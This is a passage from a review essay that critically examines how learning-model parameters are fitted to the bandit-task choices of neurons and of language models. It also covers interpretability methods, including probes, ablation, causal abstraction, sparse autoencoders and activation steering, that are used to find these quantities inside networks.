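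A neuron that does respond to the task can also mislead the standard test. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a policy learner that keeps one number, $W$, and chooses action 1 with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-W}}$$

After each trial, $W$ changes by

$$\Delta W = \alpha\,(2R-1)(a-P)$$

where $R$ is 1 for a reward and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is 1 if the learner chose action 1 and 0 if it chose action 2. With $\alpha$ at 0.17 and $W$ at 0, a win on action 1 raises $W$ to 0.085 and the probability of choosing it again from 0.5 to 0.521. A loss lowers the probability to 0.479. The learner never estimates what either action pays, but a researcher can still fit a Rescorla-Wagner model to its choices and calculate two action values.

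Neurons that follow the probability of choice, $P$, correlate with both action values, in opposite directions. Because firing is noisy, often only one correlation is strong enough to pass the test, so the neuron appears to track a single value. This happened with 38% of the simulated neurons. To tell the two kinds of neuron apart, the researchers recommend mixing the reward probabilities at random from trial to trial and testing whether a neuron responds to both the sum and the difference of the action values. A true action-value neuron should respond to both, but a neuron that follows $P$ should respond only to the difference.

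Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, defended the evidence for value neurons by reanalysing their own earlier recordings from rats and monkeys. They argued that comparing sessions can be too strict a test. In their rats' task, the better side switched at the start of every block, and blocks were of similar length, so action values in one session tended to move with or opposite to those in another. The activity of a real value neuron would therefore also correlate with action values from other sessions.

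They therefore added tests that scramble the neural data but preserve its slow fluctuations. On simulated neurons with no connection to value, these tests gave false positives at about the expected 5% rate. On the rat recordings, they still found significant numbers of action-value neurons in every region they tested except one part of the striatum. The stricter comparison between sessions also found significant numbers in several regions, including the striatum.

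This is good evidence that drift did not produce all of the original signals. It is weaker evidence that some neurons carry only the value of one action. Across the regions that Shin and colleagues studied, at most 23% of the neurons that tracked an action value were unrelated to both the sum and the difference of the values. The monkeys' recordings gave similar results, and slow drift could not have created those correlations because the values varied at random between trials. If the brain holds an estimate of each option's value, that estimate is probably spread over many neurons that also carry other information.

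## Learning models fitted to language models' choices

A study of 291 volunteers on three tasks showed that people's learning rates mostly don't carry over from one task to another. The same test is easier to run on a language model, because a researcher can give one network any number of tasks. Even so, many published fits cover one kind of task, and researchers often claim more than the choices can support. The strength of the claims varies between two of these studies, an early one of Claude v1.3 and a 2026 one of DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5.

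### Optimistic learning in Claude

Schubert and colleagues ran Claude v1.3 through their casino task 50 times. In one casino both machines paid out 25% of the time, in another both paid out 75% of the time, and in the remaining two one machine paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. The sampling temperature was 0, so the runs differed mainly in the rewards, the letters on the machines and the order of the visits.

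A model with two learning rates fitted better than the ordinary Rescorla-Wagner model, with an average probability of 0.93. Its learning rates were 0.87 for outcomes better than expected and 0.10 for outcomes worse than expected. People in an earlier study of the same task showed a similar but weaker asymmetry.

These rates are extreme. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, one win raises a machine's value from a starting point of 0.5 to 0.935, and it then takes six losses in a row to bring the value back below 0.5. Such a learner sticks with a machine long after it starts losing.

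In a second experiment, the prompt also listed what the other machine would have paid. The asymmetry reversed for that machine, so bad news about the rejected option counted for more than good news. In a third experiment, some lines of the prompt said that "someone else played". One learning rate was enough to fit those visits, but fitting Claude's own visits again required two, 0.35 and 0.08.

Schubert and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch to win as much as possible in these tasks. The trained networks outperformed both Claude and people, and learning models fitted to the networks' choices showed the same three patterns. The researchers suggest that asymmetric learning may be a rational strategy in these tasks.

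The evidence for the summary claim is reasonable, although the comparison included only models with different numbers of learning rates. But Schubert and colleagues also call the fitted parameters a "window into the behavior of the agent" and write in their introduction that in-context learning "implements an asymmetric updating rule". The second statement is an update claim, which is true only if the network calculates prediction errors and weights them by their sign. The choices cannot establish this, and Schubert and colleagues accept in their discussion that some other process might explain the pattern.

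The disposition claim has partial support. Claude's own choices showed the asymmetry in all three experiments, but the learning rate for good outcomes fell from 0.87 in the first to 0.35 in the third. The experiments also differed in their payoffs, number of casinos and instructions, so it is unclear what lowered the rate.

### What repetition would predict

The obvious alternative explanation is a tendency to repeat choices, which can look like asymmetric learning when the fitted model has no term for repetition. None of Schubert and colleagues' models had such a term. The results to expect from repetition in their experiments depend on what the language model repeats, which might be its own latest choice or whichever of the two machine letters appeared last in the prompt.

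| Experiment | Fitted pattern | Repeating its own choice | Copying the last letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen machine's outcome | Higher rate for good outcomes | Same | Same |
| Both outcomes | Reversed for the rejected machine | Same | Frequent switching, since the rejected machine is listed last |
| Someone else's visits | One rate is enough | Same | Higher rate for good outcomes here too |

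The second row needs explanation. A participant who keeps playing machine H regardless of the outcomes will seem to ignore good news about machine E. A learning model can fit this behavior only with a low learning rate for good news about E, which makes the rate for bad news look high by comparison.

If Claude tended to repeat its own choices, all three results would therefore come out in the direction observed. Copying the last letter would not produce this pattern, so Claude must at least have distinguished lines about its own plays from the rest. The third result is also less decisive than it sounds, because the model with a single rate for other people's visits had an average probability of only 0.77, and the BIC's penalty for an extra learning rate could have hidden a small asymmetry.

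Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the average reward Claude missed by not choosing the better machine fell by almost half between the first visit to a casino and the last. A fair comparison would require fitting a model with two learning rates and a gradual choice trace, as Sugawara and Katahira did for people, and measuring how much asymmetry remains.

Schubert and colleagues call the pattern in the second experiment confirmation bias, but language models don't show this bias everywhere. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), language models answered a question and then received advice. They gave too much weight to advice that opposed their answer, whether or not they could still see that answer. If confirmation bias were a general trait of language models, we would expect the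 opposite. One suggested explanation for the excess weight is that training on human preferences makes models too deferential.

### An inverse temperature at its limit

In the March 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, the prompt describes a space explorer who visits planet X or planet Y and finds either 100 gold coins or nothing. In one condition, both planets pay 25% of the time. In the other, X pays 75% of the time and Y 25%.

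The language models almost always visited X first and soon settled on one planet. With equal planets and a sampling temperature of 0, DeepSeek made at least 80% of its visits to a single planet in 97% of runs. DeepSeek and Gemini changed planets after only 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%.

Wang and colleagues fitted a Rescorla-Wagner model with one learning rate. Across language models and sampling settings, the average learning rate was between 0.09 and 0.22 with equal planets and between 0.17 and 0.33 with unequal ones. The researchers capped the inverse temperature at 5 to keep it interpretable. It was above 4.98 in every condition except Gemini at a sampling temperature of 2 with unequal planets, where it was 0.93.

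The cap restricts what the model can predict. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, two values can differ by at most 1, and an inverse temperature of 5 then gives the better planet a probability of 0.993. But a difference of 1 would require a planet that always pays. With equal planets, the value of the favourite is about 0.25 on average. If the other planet is still at 0, the probability of staying is

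$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-5 \times 0.25}} \approx 0.78$$

The fitted model therefore predicts that the language model will leave its favourite planet on about 22% of trials, far more often than it did. Predicting a 3% chance of leaving would require an inverse temperature of about 14, so the estimate of 5 mostly reflects where the researchers placed the cap. The problem is smaller with unequal planets, because a value of 0.75 already gives a 98% chance of staying.

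These calculations assume that wins entered the fit as 1. Wang and colleagues do not state this, though they scored invalid answers as failures with a reward of 0. A second problem arises if losses count as 0. All values start at 0, so a loss before the first win produces a prediction error of 0 and leaves the values unchanged. Until the first win, the model therefore gives both options a probability of one half, whatever the learning rate and inverse temperature.

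The published averages can't show whether the coin-toss prediction is wrong, though the 22% prediction for later trials clearly is. The language models stayed after 97% of losses, but with about 75 losses per run, the remaining 3% is only about two changes of planet, and both could have come before the first win. In one condition with equal planets, DeepSeek nearly always started with X and then kept to one planet, yet its visits were split evenly between X and Y on average, so many runs must have moved to Y early on.

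Wang and colleagues defend the ceiling as "genuine over-determinism in policy rather than a boundary-induced distortion". They are right that the choices were extremely consistent, and the estimate would probably have been higher without the cap. But a high inverse temperature means that choices closely follow differences in value, and a language model that kept choosing the same planet out of habit would be just as consistent. They acknowledge something like this at the end of the paper, where they propose adding a repetition term to test whether the ceiling reflects misspecification. Until someone runs that test, their abstract's claim that the fit revealed the models' strategies is too strong.

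The learning rates are also uncertain. With the inverse temperature stuck at 5, the learning rate is the only other parameter that can account for the language models' persistence, so its estimates may partly reflect effects unrelated to learning.

Wang and colleagues call the language models "parameter-locked" because changing the sampling settings made little difference to the fit. The cap on the inverse temperature largely guarantees this result for that parameter. The learning rates depended on the task, and were generally higher with unequal planets. The best-supported disposition is behavioural: these language models rarely left a planet once they had settled on it, except under the most random sampling settings.

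### Newer models and changing payouts

The same group then tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), using a task where the better planet changes several times. The changes followed either a fixed cycle or a random order. Each run had 250 trials, and every visit won or lost 100 coins. The researchers coded these outcomes as +1 and −1, so even a first loss lowers a planet's value.

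The two fitted models both have separate learning rates for gains and losses. The extended model also updates the value of the unchosen planet, as if that planet had delivered the opposite outcome. This second update is a fraction $\kappa$ of the usual one. For example, with a learning rate of 0.369 and a $\kappa$ of 0.848, a first win on planet E raises its value from 0 to 0.369 and lowers the other planet's from 0 to −0.313.

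| Language model and order | Plain model: gain rate, loss rate | Plain model: inverse temperature | Extended model: gain rate, loss rate | Extended model: inverse temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, fixed | 0.42, 0.03 | 3.3 | 0.47, 0.02 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek, random | 0.14, 0.03 | 7.5 | 0.52, 0.02 | 2.5 |
| Gemini, fixed | 0.25, 0.26 | 7.4 | 0.37, 0.14 | 4.7 |
| Gemini, random | 0.25, 0.26 | 8.5 | 0.38, 0.15 | 5.6 |
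| GPT-5.2, fixed | 0.20, 0.12 | 5.9 | 0.26, 0.08 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.2, random | 0.18, 0.11 | 7.0 | 0.26, 0.09 | 3.8 |

According to the plain model, Gemini learns equally from gains and losses, but according to the extended model, it learns more than twice as much from gains as from losses. The random order lowers DeepSeek's learning rate for gains by two-thirds in the plain model and raises it slightly in the extended one.

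DeepSeek's loss rate is close to zero throughout, which matches its raw choices. It changed planets after fewer than 4% of losses, compared with 21% to 24% for Gemini and GPT-5.2 and about half for people.

The new estimates also suggest that the earlier cap was too low. The gap between +1 and −1 is twice the gap between 1 and 0, so an inverse temperature of 7.5 here corresponds to 15 on the other scale. After this conversion, every estimate from the plain model is above 5, although the language models and task were different.

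Wang and colleagues are more cautious here about interpretation. They call the parameters "model-implied process descriptors rather than literal psychological constants" and advise treating any claim about determinism as a claim about a class of models. This is close to an as-if reading. But they also conclude that the language models are rigid for different reasons, DeepSeek because it neglects losses and Gemini more because it exaggerates the difference between the planets. They recommend different remedies, such as having a model explain what a loss implies or evaluate the unchosen option on every trial.

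Trying those remedies would test the stronger claim. If the diagnosis is right, asking the models to evaluate the unchosen planet should help Gemini more than DeepSeek, and asking them to explain losses should help DeepSeek more. If both prompts helped both models equally, we couldn't infer what makes each one rigid from the difference between their fitted parameters.

### Wording and reward scale

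In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral five bandit tasks, each in two wordings, with 30 runs of each combination. One wording neutrally listed the outcomes of both machines in a pair, and the other also explicitly compared those outcomes. After the learning phase, the language models had to choose between machines from different pairs.

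In the fitted model, the value $v$ of a reward depends partly on how it compares with the alternative:

$$v = (1-\omega)\,x_{\text{abs}} + \omega\,x_{\text{rel}}$$

Here $x_{\text{abs}}$ is the reward's position, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. With two machines, $x_{\text{rel}}$ is 1 for the better outcome of the trial and 0 for the worse one, and $\omega$ is the weight given to this comparison.

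Suppose one machine pays $18 and was paired with a $15 machine, while another pays $27 and was paired with a $30 machine. Rewards in the task run from $15 to $36. With the neutral wording's average $\omega$ of 0.131, the $18 machine is worth about 0.26 and the $27 machine about 0.50. With the comparative wording's average of 0.264, they are worth 0.37 and 0.42. At this phase's average inverse temperature of about 11.3, the chance of choosing the $27 machine falls from 94% to 64%.

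The weight of the comparison doubled when the wording changed, but the average learning rates barely changed. For outcomes that confirmed a choice, the rate was 0.48 with the neutral wording and 0.51 with the comparative wording. For outcomes that counted against a choice, the rates were 0.17 and 0.18, respectively.

This is the best evidence so far that a language model's learning rate can stay stable when the prompt changes, but it has limits. Each average combines 20 estimates, one for every pairing of a language model with a task. The margin of error around the 0.48 implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.28 among those estimates, so the learning rate of one language model in one task poorly predicts the others. The fitted learning models also had no repetition term, and Hayes and colleagues note that a higher learning rate for confirming outcomes makes the fitted learner more likely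 to repeat its choices.

Rewards in these tasks ranged from a tenth of a euro to about 90 dollars. However, the fitted model converts every reward to a value between 0 and 1 before learning, so the fit can't show whether larger numbers in the prompt change the learning rate. The tasks also differed in many other ways. A direct test would multiply every payout in one prompt by ten and change nothing else, but none of the studies discussed here did this.

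Hayes and colleagues included a term for position, and its average estimate implies a 76% chance of choosing the first-listed of two machines with equal value. Schubert and colleagues randomised the order, which prevents a consistent advantage for one machine, but position bias still adds choices that values don't explain. In their later study, Wang and colleagues swapped the order and the letters and found similar learning curves. They did not report new parameter estimates for these variants, and they left broader changes of wording to future work.

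### Thinking before choosing

Zhang and colleagues fitted their model of exploration to language models, algorithms and people. They compared language models' direct answers with answers given after written reasoning. To vary the reasoning, they told GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to think out loud, and changed the thinking settings of o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

With two machines and steady payouts, thinking generally made choices less random and increased the preference for less familiar machines. o3-mini on its high setting showed this preference more strongly than people did. Changing the sampling temperature had no systematic effect. So the same network can have quite different fitted parameters depending on whether it reasons before it answers, and a report of its learning or exploration has to state whether it did.

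In the task with four machines and drifting payouts, the uncertainty parameter was negative for most language models, even with thinking. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to explore unfamiliar machines effectively.

The language models that answered directly chose more randomly than people in both tasks and repeated choices less in the two-machine task. Wang and colleagues found almost the reverse, with near-deterministic choices and very little switching. The two studies used different language models, and the machines in Zhang and colleagues' study paid varying amounts instead of all or nothing. Either difference could explain the contrast, but it is clearly too general to conclude that language models are rigid.

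Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found that language models and people both gave too little weight to rare events, on average, when making repeated choices with feedback. But the language models reacted strongly to the most recent outcomes, while people responded in more complex ways. Fitting a Rescorla-Wagner model to such a strong recency effect would give a high learning rate, whereas the rates in Wang and colleagues' planet task were low.

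### A winning model that plays differently

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, checked whether the winning model could reproduce the behaviour, a step many fitting studies omit. In their game, an employee chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. People and language models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to them.

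One candidate model learns only from rewards. A second tracks how often the employer inspects, and a third also accounts for how the employee's choices will influence the employer. In some runs, the prompt included an instruction for the language model to predict the employer's move first.

| Participant | Winning model | Worked: actual, simulated | Changed choice: actual, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
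| DeepSeek | Rewards only | 1%, 66% | 0.4%, 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Rewards only | 5%, 59% | 4%, 9% |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | Tracks the employer | 40%, 34% | 39%, 40% |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | Considers its influence | 47%, 44% | 70%, 69% |
| GPT-5 | Considers its influence | 34%, 32% | 53%, 43% |
| People | Considers their influence | 34%, 35% | 46%, 48% |

DeepSeek shirked in almost every round. The reward learner predicted DeepSeek's next choice better than the other candidate models did, but when it generated its own choices, it gradually learned to work. It therefore fails even as a summary of DeepSeek's behavior. A researcher who relied only on the model comparison would have reported a learning rate for a participant that showed hardly any sign of learning.

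Asking DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 for a prediction changed which cognitive model best fit each one's choices. Sohail and colleagues interpret this change as a sign of more sophisticated reasoning. But in one description of their method, the prediction determines the choice, so the prompt may have supplied part of the strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the same request made DeepSeek's best-fitting model less sophisticated, changing it from one that adapts to how deeply the opponent reasons to one that only tracks the opponent's past moves.

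Sohail and colleagues also tested whether the third model's parameters were related to behaviour as expected. People who gave more weight to their influence on the employer changed their choices more often and earned more. Among language models, these relations were weaker and incomplete, and the researchers consider the relations interpretable only for people. Repeated runs of one network under one prompt produce nearly identical parameters, so they provide little of the variation between participants that such a test requires.

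## Finding and changing the fitted quantities inside a network

Researchers often can't tell from a language model's choices whether it contains the quantities that a cognitive model posits, but they can also look inside the network. If a developer has published the network's weights, anyone with enough computing power can record every number it calculates while processing a prompt, change some of those numbers, and let the calculation continue. With this access, which has no equivalent for brains, researchers can test for a latent variable, such as the estimated value of a slot machine, much more directly than by fitting a model to choices.

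### Reading, disrupting and swapping

The simplest tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. Suppose a researcher gives a language model a thousand bandit prompts, records the activations at the end of each, and uses the Rescorla-Wagner rule to calculate machine A's value for each prompt. If a weighted sum of the activations predicts that value on new prompts, the activations contain information about it.

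However, the network may not use that information. Its prompt lists every past outcome, so even if the network only stored the list, a powerful enough probe could calculate the value itself. A probe can also succeed because both series drift slowly, as with the false value neurons in animal recordings.

Disruption tests whether the network uses the activations. The researcher sets them to zero, for example, and checks whether the choices change. If the choices change, the activations mattered, but not necessarily because they carried the value. Disrupting them may have damaged something else that the choices depend on. Researchers therefore also disrupt other activations for comparison.

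An interchange intervention is a more demanding test than setting activations to zero. The researcher runs the network on two prompts and copies the relevant activations from one run into the other, leaving everything else alone. The cognitive model must then predict the new output, not just that the output will change. The copied activations also come from a real run, whereas zeroed activations may put the network in a state that no prompt would produce.

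In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. A probe tests whether the state carries the information, and a disruption tests whether the system uses it. A swap can make the state wrong and show whether the output goes wrong in the matching way.

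### One swapped value

In the running example, the learning rate is 0.3 and the inverse temperature is 5. After machine A pays 1, 0 and 1, its value is 0.6185, and the chance of choosing it over machine B, whose value is still 0.5, is 64%. In a second prompt, A has paid nothing three times, so its value is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.1715 and the chance of choosing it is 16%.

Suppose a researcher thinks that certain activations carry A's value, and copies them from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the chance of choosing A should fall from 64% to 16%, even though the first prompt still lists two wins for A. A fall to 40% would suggest that the activations carry only part of the value, or something related to it. The researcher would repeat the swap with many pairs of prompts and compare each result with the prediction for that pair.

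A swap can also test the claim that the network corrects its old value by a fraction of the prediction error. The researcher leaves the swapped activations in place and adds a line to the prompt in which A pays 1. A network that updates its stored value should raise it from 0.1715 to 0.42 (0.1715 + 0.3 × 0.8285) and choose A 40% of the time. A network that recalculates the value from the whole list should get 0.73 and choose A 76% of the time. Without the swap, both networks would make the same choices.

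A transformer's design limits how many updates it can make in a row. It is a stack of blocks, and what one block computes can influence later parts of the prompt only through higher blocks. A network with 80 blocks that answers without writing out its reasoning therefore can't perform 100 updates one after another. It could still reach the same values by using attention to weight the past rewards.

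### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is the general theory behind such swaps. It describes both the algorithm and the network as sets of variables, each calculated from others, and allows a researcher to fix any variable and run the rest. Let $L$ be the network, $H$ the algorithm and $i$ a change to the network. The algorithm matches the network if there is a mapping $\tau$ from network states to algorithm states, and a mapping $\omega$ from changes in one to changes in the other, such that

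$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

A researcher can change the network, run it, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. Alternatively, the researcher can translate the change into those terms, make it in the algorithm, and run the algorithm. Both methods must give the same result for every change the mapping covers.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task from animal psychology. A participant sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. The obvious algorithm checks each pair for a match and compares the results. In a small hand-built network for the task, two units handle the first pair. One computes the first input minus the second, the other computes the second minus the first, and each replaces a negative result with zero. Both units are therefore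 0 when the inputs match, while inputs of 1 and 0 set the units to 1 and 0. The algorithm's variable "the first pair matches" corresponds to the two units being equal, and neither unit alone is enough to determine its value.

In trained networks, variables usually don't line up so neatly with neurons. In earlier work on a network trained for this task, Geiger and others could not match the algorithm's variables to separate groups of neurons. They succeeded after rotating the activations, which means reading weighted combinations of neurons instead of individual ones. They used a computer to search for the rotation under which swaps produced the outputs the algorithm predicts.

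### Mappings that match almost anything

A more flexible mapping makes a match easier to find. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with no limit on flexibility, and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information in the input, that each layer could lead to any of the possible answers, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables.

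Suppose, for example, that a layer of a network doing a bandit task preserves the list of past rewards in some form. A complicated enough mapping can decode the list, calculate 0.6185 from it, and output the result as "the network's value of A". When the researcher swaps in another value, the mapping can translate it into whatever activations produce the required answer. The mapping then performs the calculation that the researcher attributes to the network. If such mappings are allowed, the same network would match both the step-by-step learner and the weighted sum.

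Sutter and colleagues found that computers can learn such mappings in practice. They tested Pythia language models of various sizes on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The network has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one inner variable records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible mapping, swaps produced the predicted answer 100% of the time, even in untrained networks with random weights, which could not do the task. With linear mappings, such as rotations, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained network.

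With the flexible mappings, the swaps also mostly stopped working when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem as part of their answer to it. They see nothing wrong with a strange mapping that works if someone only wants to control one network on a fixed set of inputs. But people usually want an explanation that also predicts what a system will do in new cases. A child who passes the two-pairs test with shapes and faces by comparing each pair should also pass it with arrows pointing up and down. A mapping tailored to the old inputs gives no reason to expect this, while one that follows how the network stores things might. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear mappings help predict a language model's answers on changed versions of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

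This reply seems right to me, but it doesn't establish that the correct mappings are linear. Small recurrent networks can store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, although Geiger and colleagues know of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues also lean towards linear mappings, but admit that they can't justify this formally. A practical safeguard for a bandit task would be to choose the mapping using prompts about casinos, then run the swaps with the same mapping on prompts about planets with different payouts.

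### Prediction errors in Llama 3

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed search for a learning model's latent variables inside a language model. The study used Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model with 80 blocks. In the main task, Llama first chose left or right, which led to an apple or an orange and earned no points. It then chose left or right again and received points. The rules were deterministic. Each of the 100 runs lasted 30 episodes, and the choices in the first seven were random.

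The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't learn the first choice, because that choice never pays. Demircan and colleagues therefore used Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning. Its prediction error also counts the value of the situation that a choice leads to:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s', a) - Q(s, a)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the current value of action $a$ in situation $s$, $s'$ is the next situation, and the discount $\gamma$, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose going right currently has a value of 2 and leads to the orange, where the better action has a value of 6. The error is 0 + 0.99 × 6 − 2 = 3.94, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the value of going right rises to 2.394.

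Llama often learned the best choices, and Q-learning predicted its behaviour better than the Rescorla-Wagner version, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 against 2,864 (lower is better). A model of pure repetition scored 5,745, which is worse than guessing. It was a weak comparison, because a repetition model with adjustable strength could at least match guessing by having its strength set to zero. The researchers suggest adding a preference for repetition to Q-learning.

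They also set the learning rate by hand, at 0.1 in this task, and averaged the prediction error over the last four transitions because this fitted well. They therefore searched the network for values and errors, not for a fitted learning rate.

Each block of Llama outputs a list of 8,192 numbers for every piece of text, and a single number often helps represent several unrelated concepts. Demircan and colleagues separated the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the list from a small number of active *features*. They then compared the features with the quantities in the Q-learning model.

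One feature in block 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction error. When the rewards or the routes changed halfway through a run, the feature jumped at about the same times as the error. Other features correlated with the values. These correlations call for caution because the researchers picked the best match from many features, and even 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation. Slow drift could also produce correlations with the values.

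The researchers then disabled the feature in block 34 by setting it to zero before each choice. Llama earned fewer points and behaved less like a Q-learner. Disabling the feature least correlated with the prediction error in the same block did not make Llama less like a Q-learner. Holding the error feature at −10 weakened the correlations with values and errors in later blocks.

### Grids and graphs without rewards

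In a second task, Llama read the moves and rewards of a separate Q-learning program navigating a 25-square grid and had to predict the program's next move. It predicted the same moves better with the true rewards in the prompt than with random ones. Throughout the network, features matched the program's values more closely than values calculated from random rewards. A simple drift with time would not explain that difference. Disabling four features that correlated at 0.75 or higher with the prediction error made Llama's predictions clearly worse, while disabling poorly correlated features in the same blocks had very little effect.

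In this task, it is unclear whose values the features track. Llama was not earning the rewards, so a feature could track the program's values as part of predicting what the program does, just as a reader can keep track of what a character wants.

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of words generated by a random walk around a hidden network of 15 points, in three clusters of five. Temporal-difference learning can also learn a table of how often each point is likely to come up in future, known as the successor representation. Llama's features correlated more strongly with this table (0.62) than with a record of which word follows which (0.49). The corresponding prediction errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.18 for a measure of surprise. Disabling one feature lowered Llama's accuracy at predicting the next word from 24.3% to 18.9%. The best possible accuracy was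 25%, because every point had four neighbours.

Together, the tasks provide good evidence that Llama carries and uses information related to prediction errors. The comparison could have been stricter, though. A feature with almost no correlation with the prediction error might do very little in the task, so disabling it would be harmless anyway. A better comparison would be a feature that is unrelated to prediction errors but as active and as important to the output as the prediction-error features.

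If the feature in block 34 is the error that corrects Llama's values, setting it to zero should stop the values from changing but leave the old ones intact, and holding it at −10 should lower the values of recent choices by a predictable amount. Demircan and colleagues reported less specific effects, worse play and weaker correlations, which would also follow if they had disrupted some other signal that Llama needs for learning. They acknowledge that they don't know how the network computes these quantities, and that their features may not generalize to other tasks or language models.

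### Value neurons during reasoning

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a representation of value inside language models as they solved mathematics problems and other reasoning tasks. They define the value of a partly written answer as the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues. A probe could estimate this probability about as well from fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer as from all of them. The researchers call this small subset "value neurons".

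They then set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of a Qwen model to zero and measured its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. The unmodified model's accuracy was 75.2%. For comparison, they did the same with random neurons and with neurons chosen by Wanda, a method for ranking neurons by importance.

| Layer | Value neurons off | Random neurons off | Wanda's neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
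| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

Turning off the value neurons in layer 2 also reduced accuracy on two other reasoning tests, by 40 and 16 percentage points, but barely affected two tests of factual recall. This suggests that the damage was not completely general. However, a small disturbance has more chances to cause a mistake in a long chain of reasoning than in a short factual answer.

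Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary. They note that the neurons they selected may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations, and that probes trained on different answers might select different neurons. The overlap would be a serious problem because zeroing very large activations could disrupt a network regardless of what those activations represent.

The same researchers report "dopamine neurons" that track prediction errors. To measure the errors, they divided an answer into paragraphs and had the language model complete the answer many times from the end of each paragraph. If 30% of the completions that start just before a paragraph are correct, and 80% of those that start just after it are, the error for that paragraph is 0.5, ignoring any discount. In their examples, one neuron's activity peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made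 a logical mistake.

A win on a slot machine valued at 0.5 also gives an error of 0.5, but that error is a different quantity. In a bandit task, the outcome comes from the world, and the error corrects an estimate that the learner will use the next time it considers that machine. A language model writing a solution isn't told whether its last paragraph was right. Its error is the change in its own chance of success, which doesn't have to correct a stored estimate, and the definition has no learning rate. The temporal-difference learning in the study happened when the researchers trained their value probe, not when the language model responded to its prompt.

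These neurons might still play a part in bandit tasks. Researchers could test this by recording their activity while the language model plays slot machines and comparing it with the errors from a fitted learning model.

### Steering as a change of prior

A network may not store a fitted parameter anywhere, so instead of looking for it, researchers can try to change it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) did this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, using a Bayesian model of how language models take on a persona. Their prompts showed the model up to 128 questions about whether it would say a given statement, each answered as a certain persona would, such as one who believes that life has no meaning. The prompts then asked a new question of the same kind, and the researchers measured the probability that the model would answer it as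 the persona would.

They combined this with activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations in one layer. To make the vector, they averaged the activations for answers that match the persona, and subtracted the average for answers that don't. They could then add the vector at different strengths, or subtract it. Their equation for the log odds of a matching answer is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

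where $m$ is the steering strength and $N$ the number of examples. In this equation, $\alpha$ is not a learning rate and $\gamma$ is not a discount. The constant $b$ represents the prior, or how strongly the language model leans towards the persona before it sees any examples. The last term is the evidence from the examples. An ideal Bayesian learner with equally informative examples would count them all equally, but $\alpha$ makes each new example count for less than the one before, because earlier studies had found this pattern in language models.

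Suppose $b$ is −4, $a$ is 2, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the evidence grows with the square root of $N$.

| Examples | Matching answers without steering | Matching answers at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 88% | 98% |

Steering adds 2 to the log odds in every row. It has the same effect as raising the prior from −4 to −2, and it cuts the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 16 to 4.

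Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants without the data from some steering strengths, then predicted the results at those strengths. For Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the observed probabilities across five personas. Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B gave similar results. The correlation was 0.96 in a task where the language model had to learn scrambled labels for the mood of financial news, and 0.87 for personas that Llama already tended to match.

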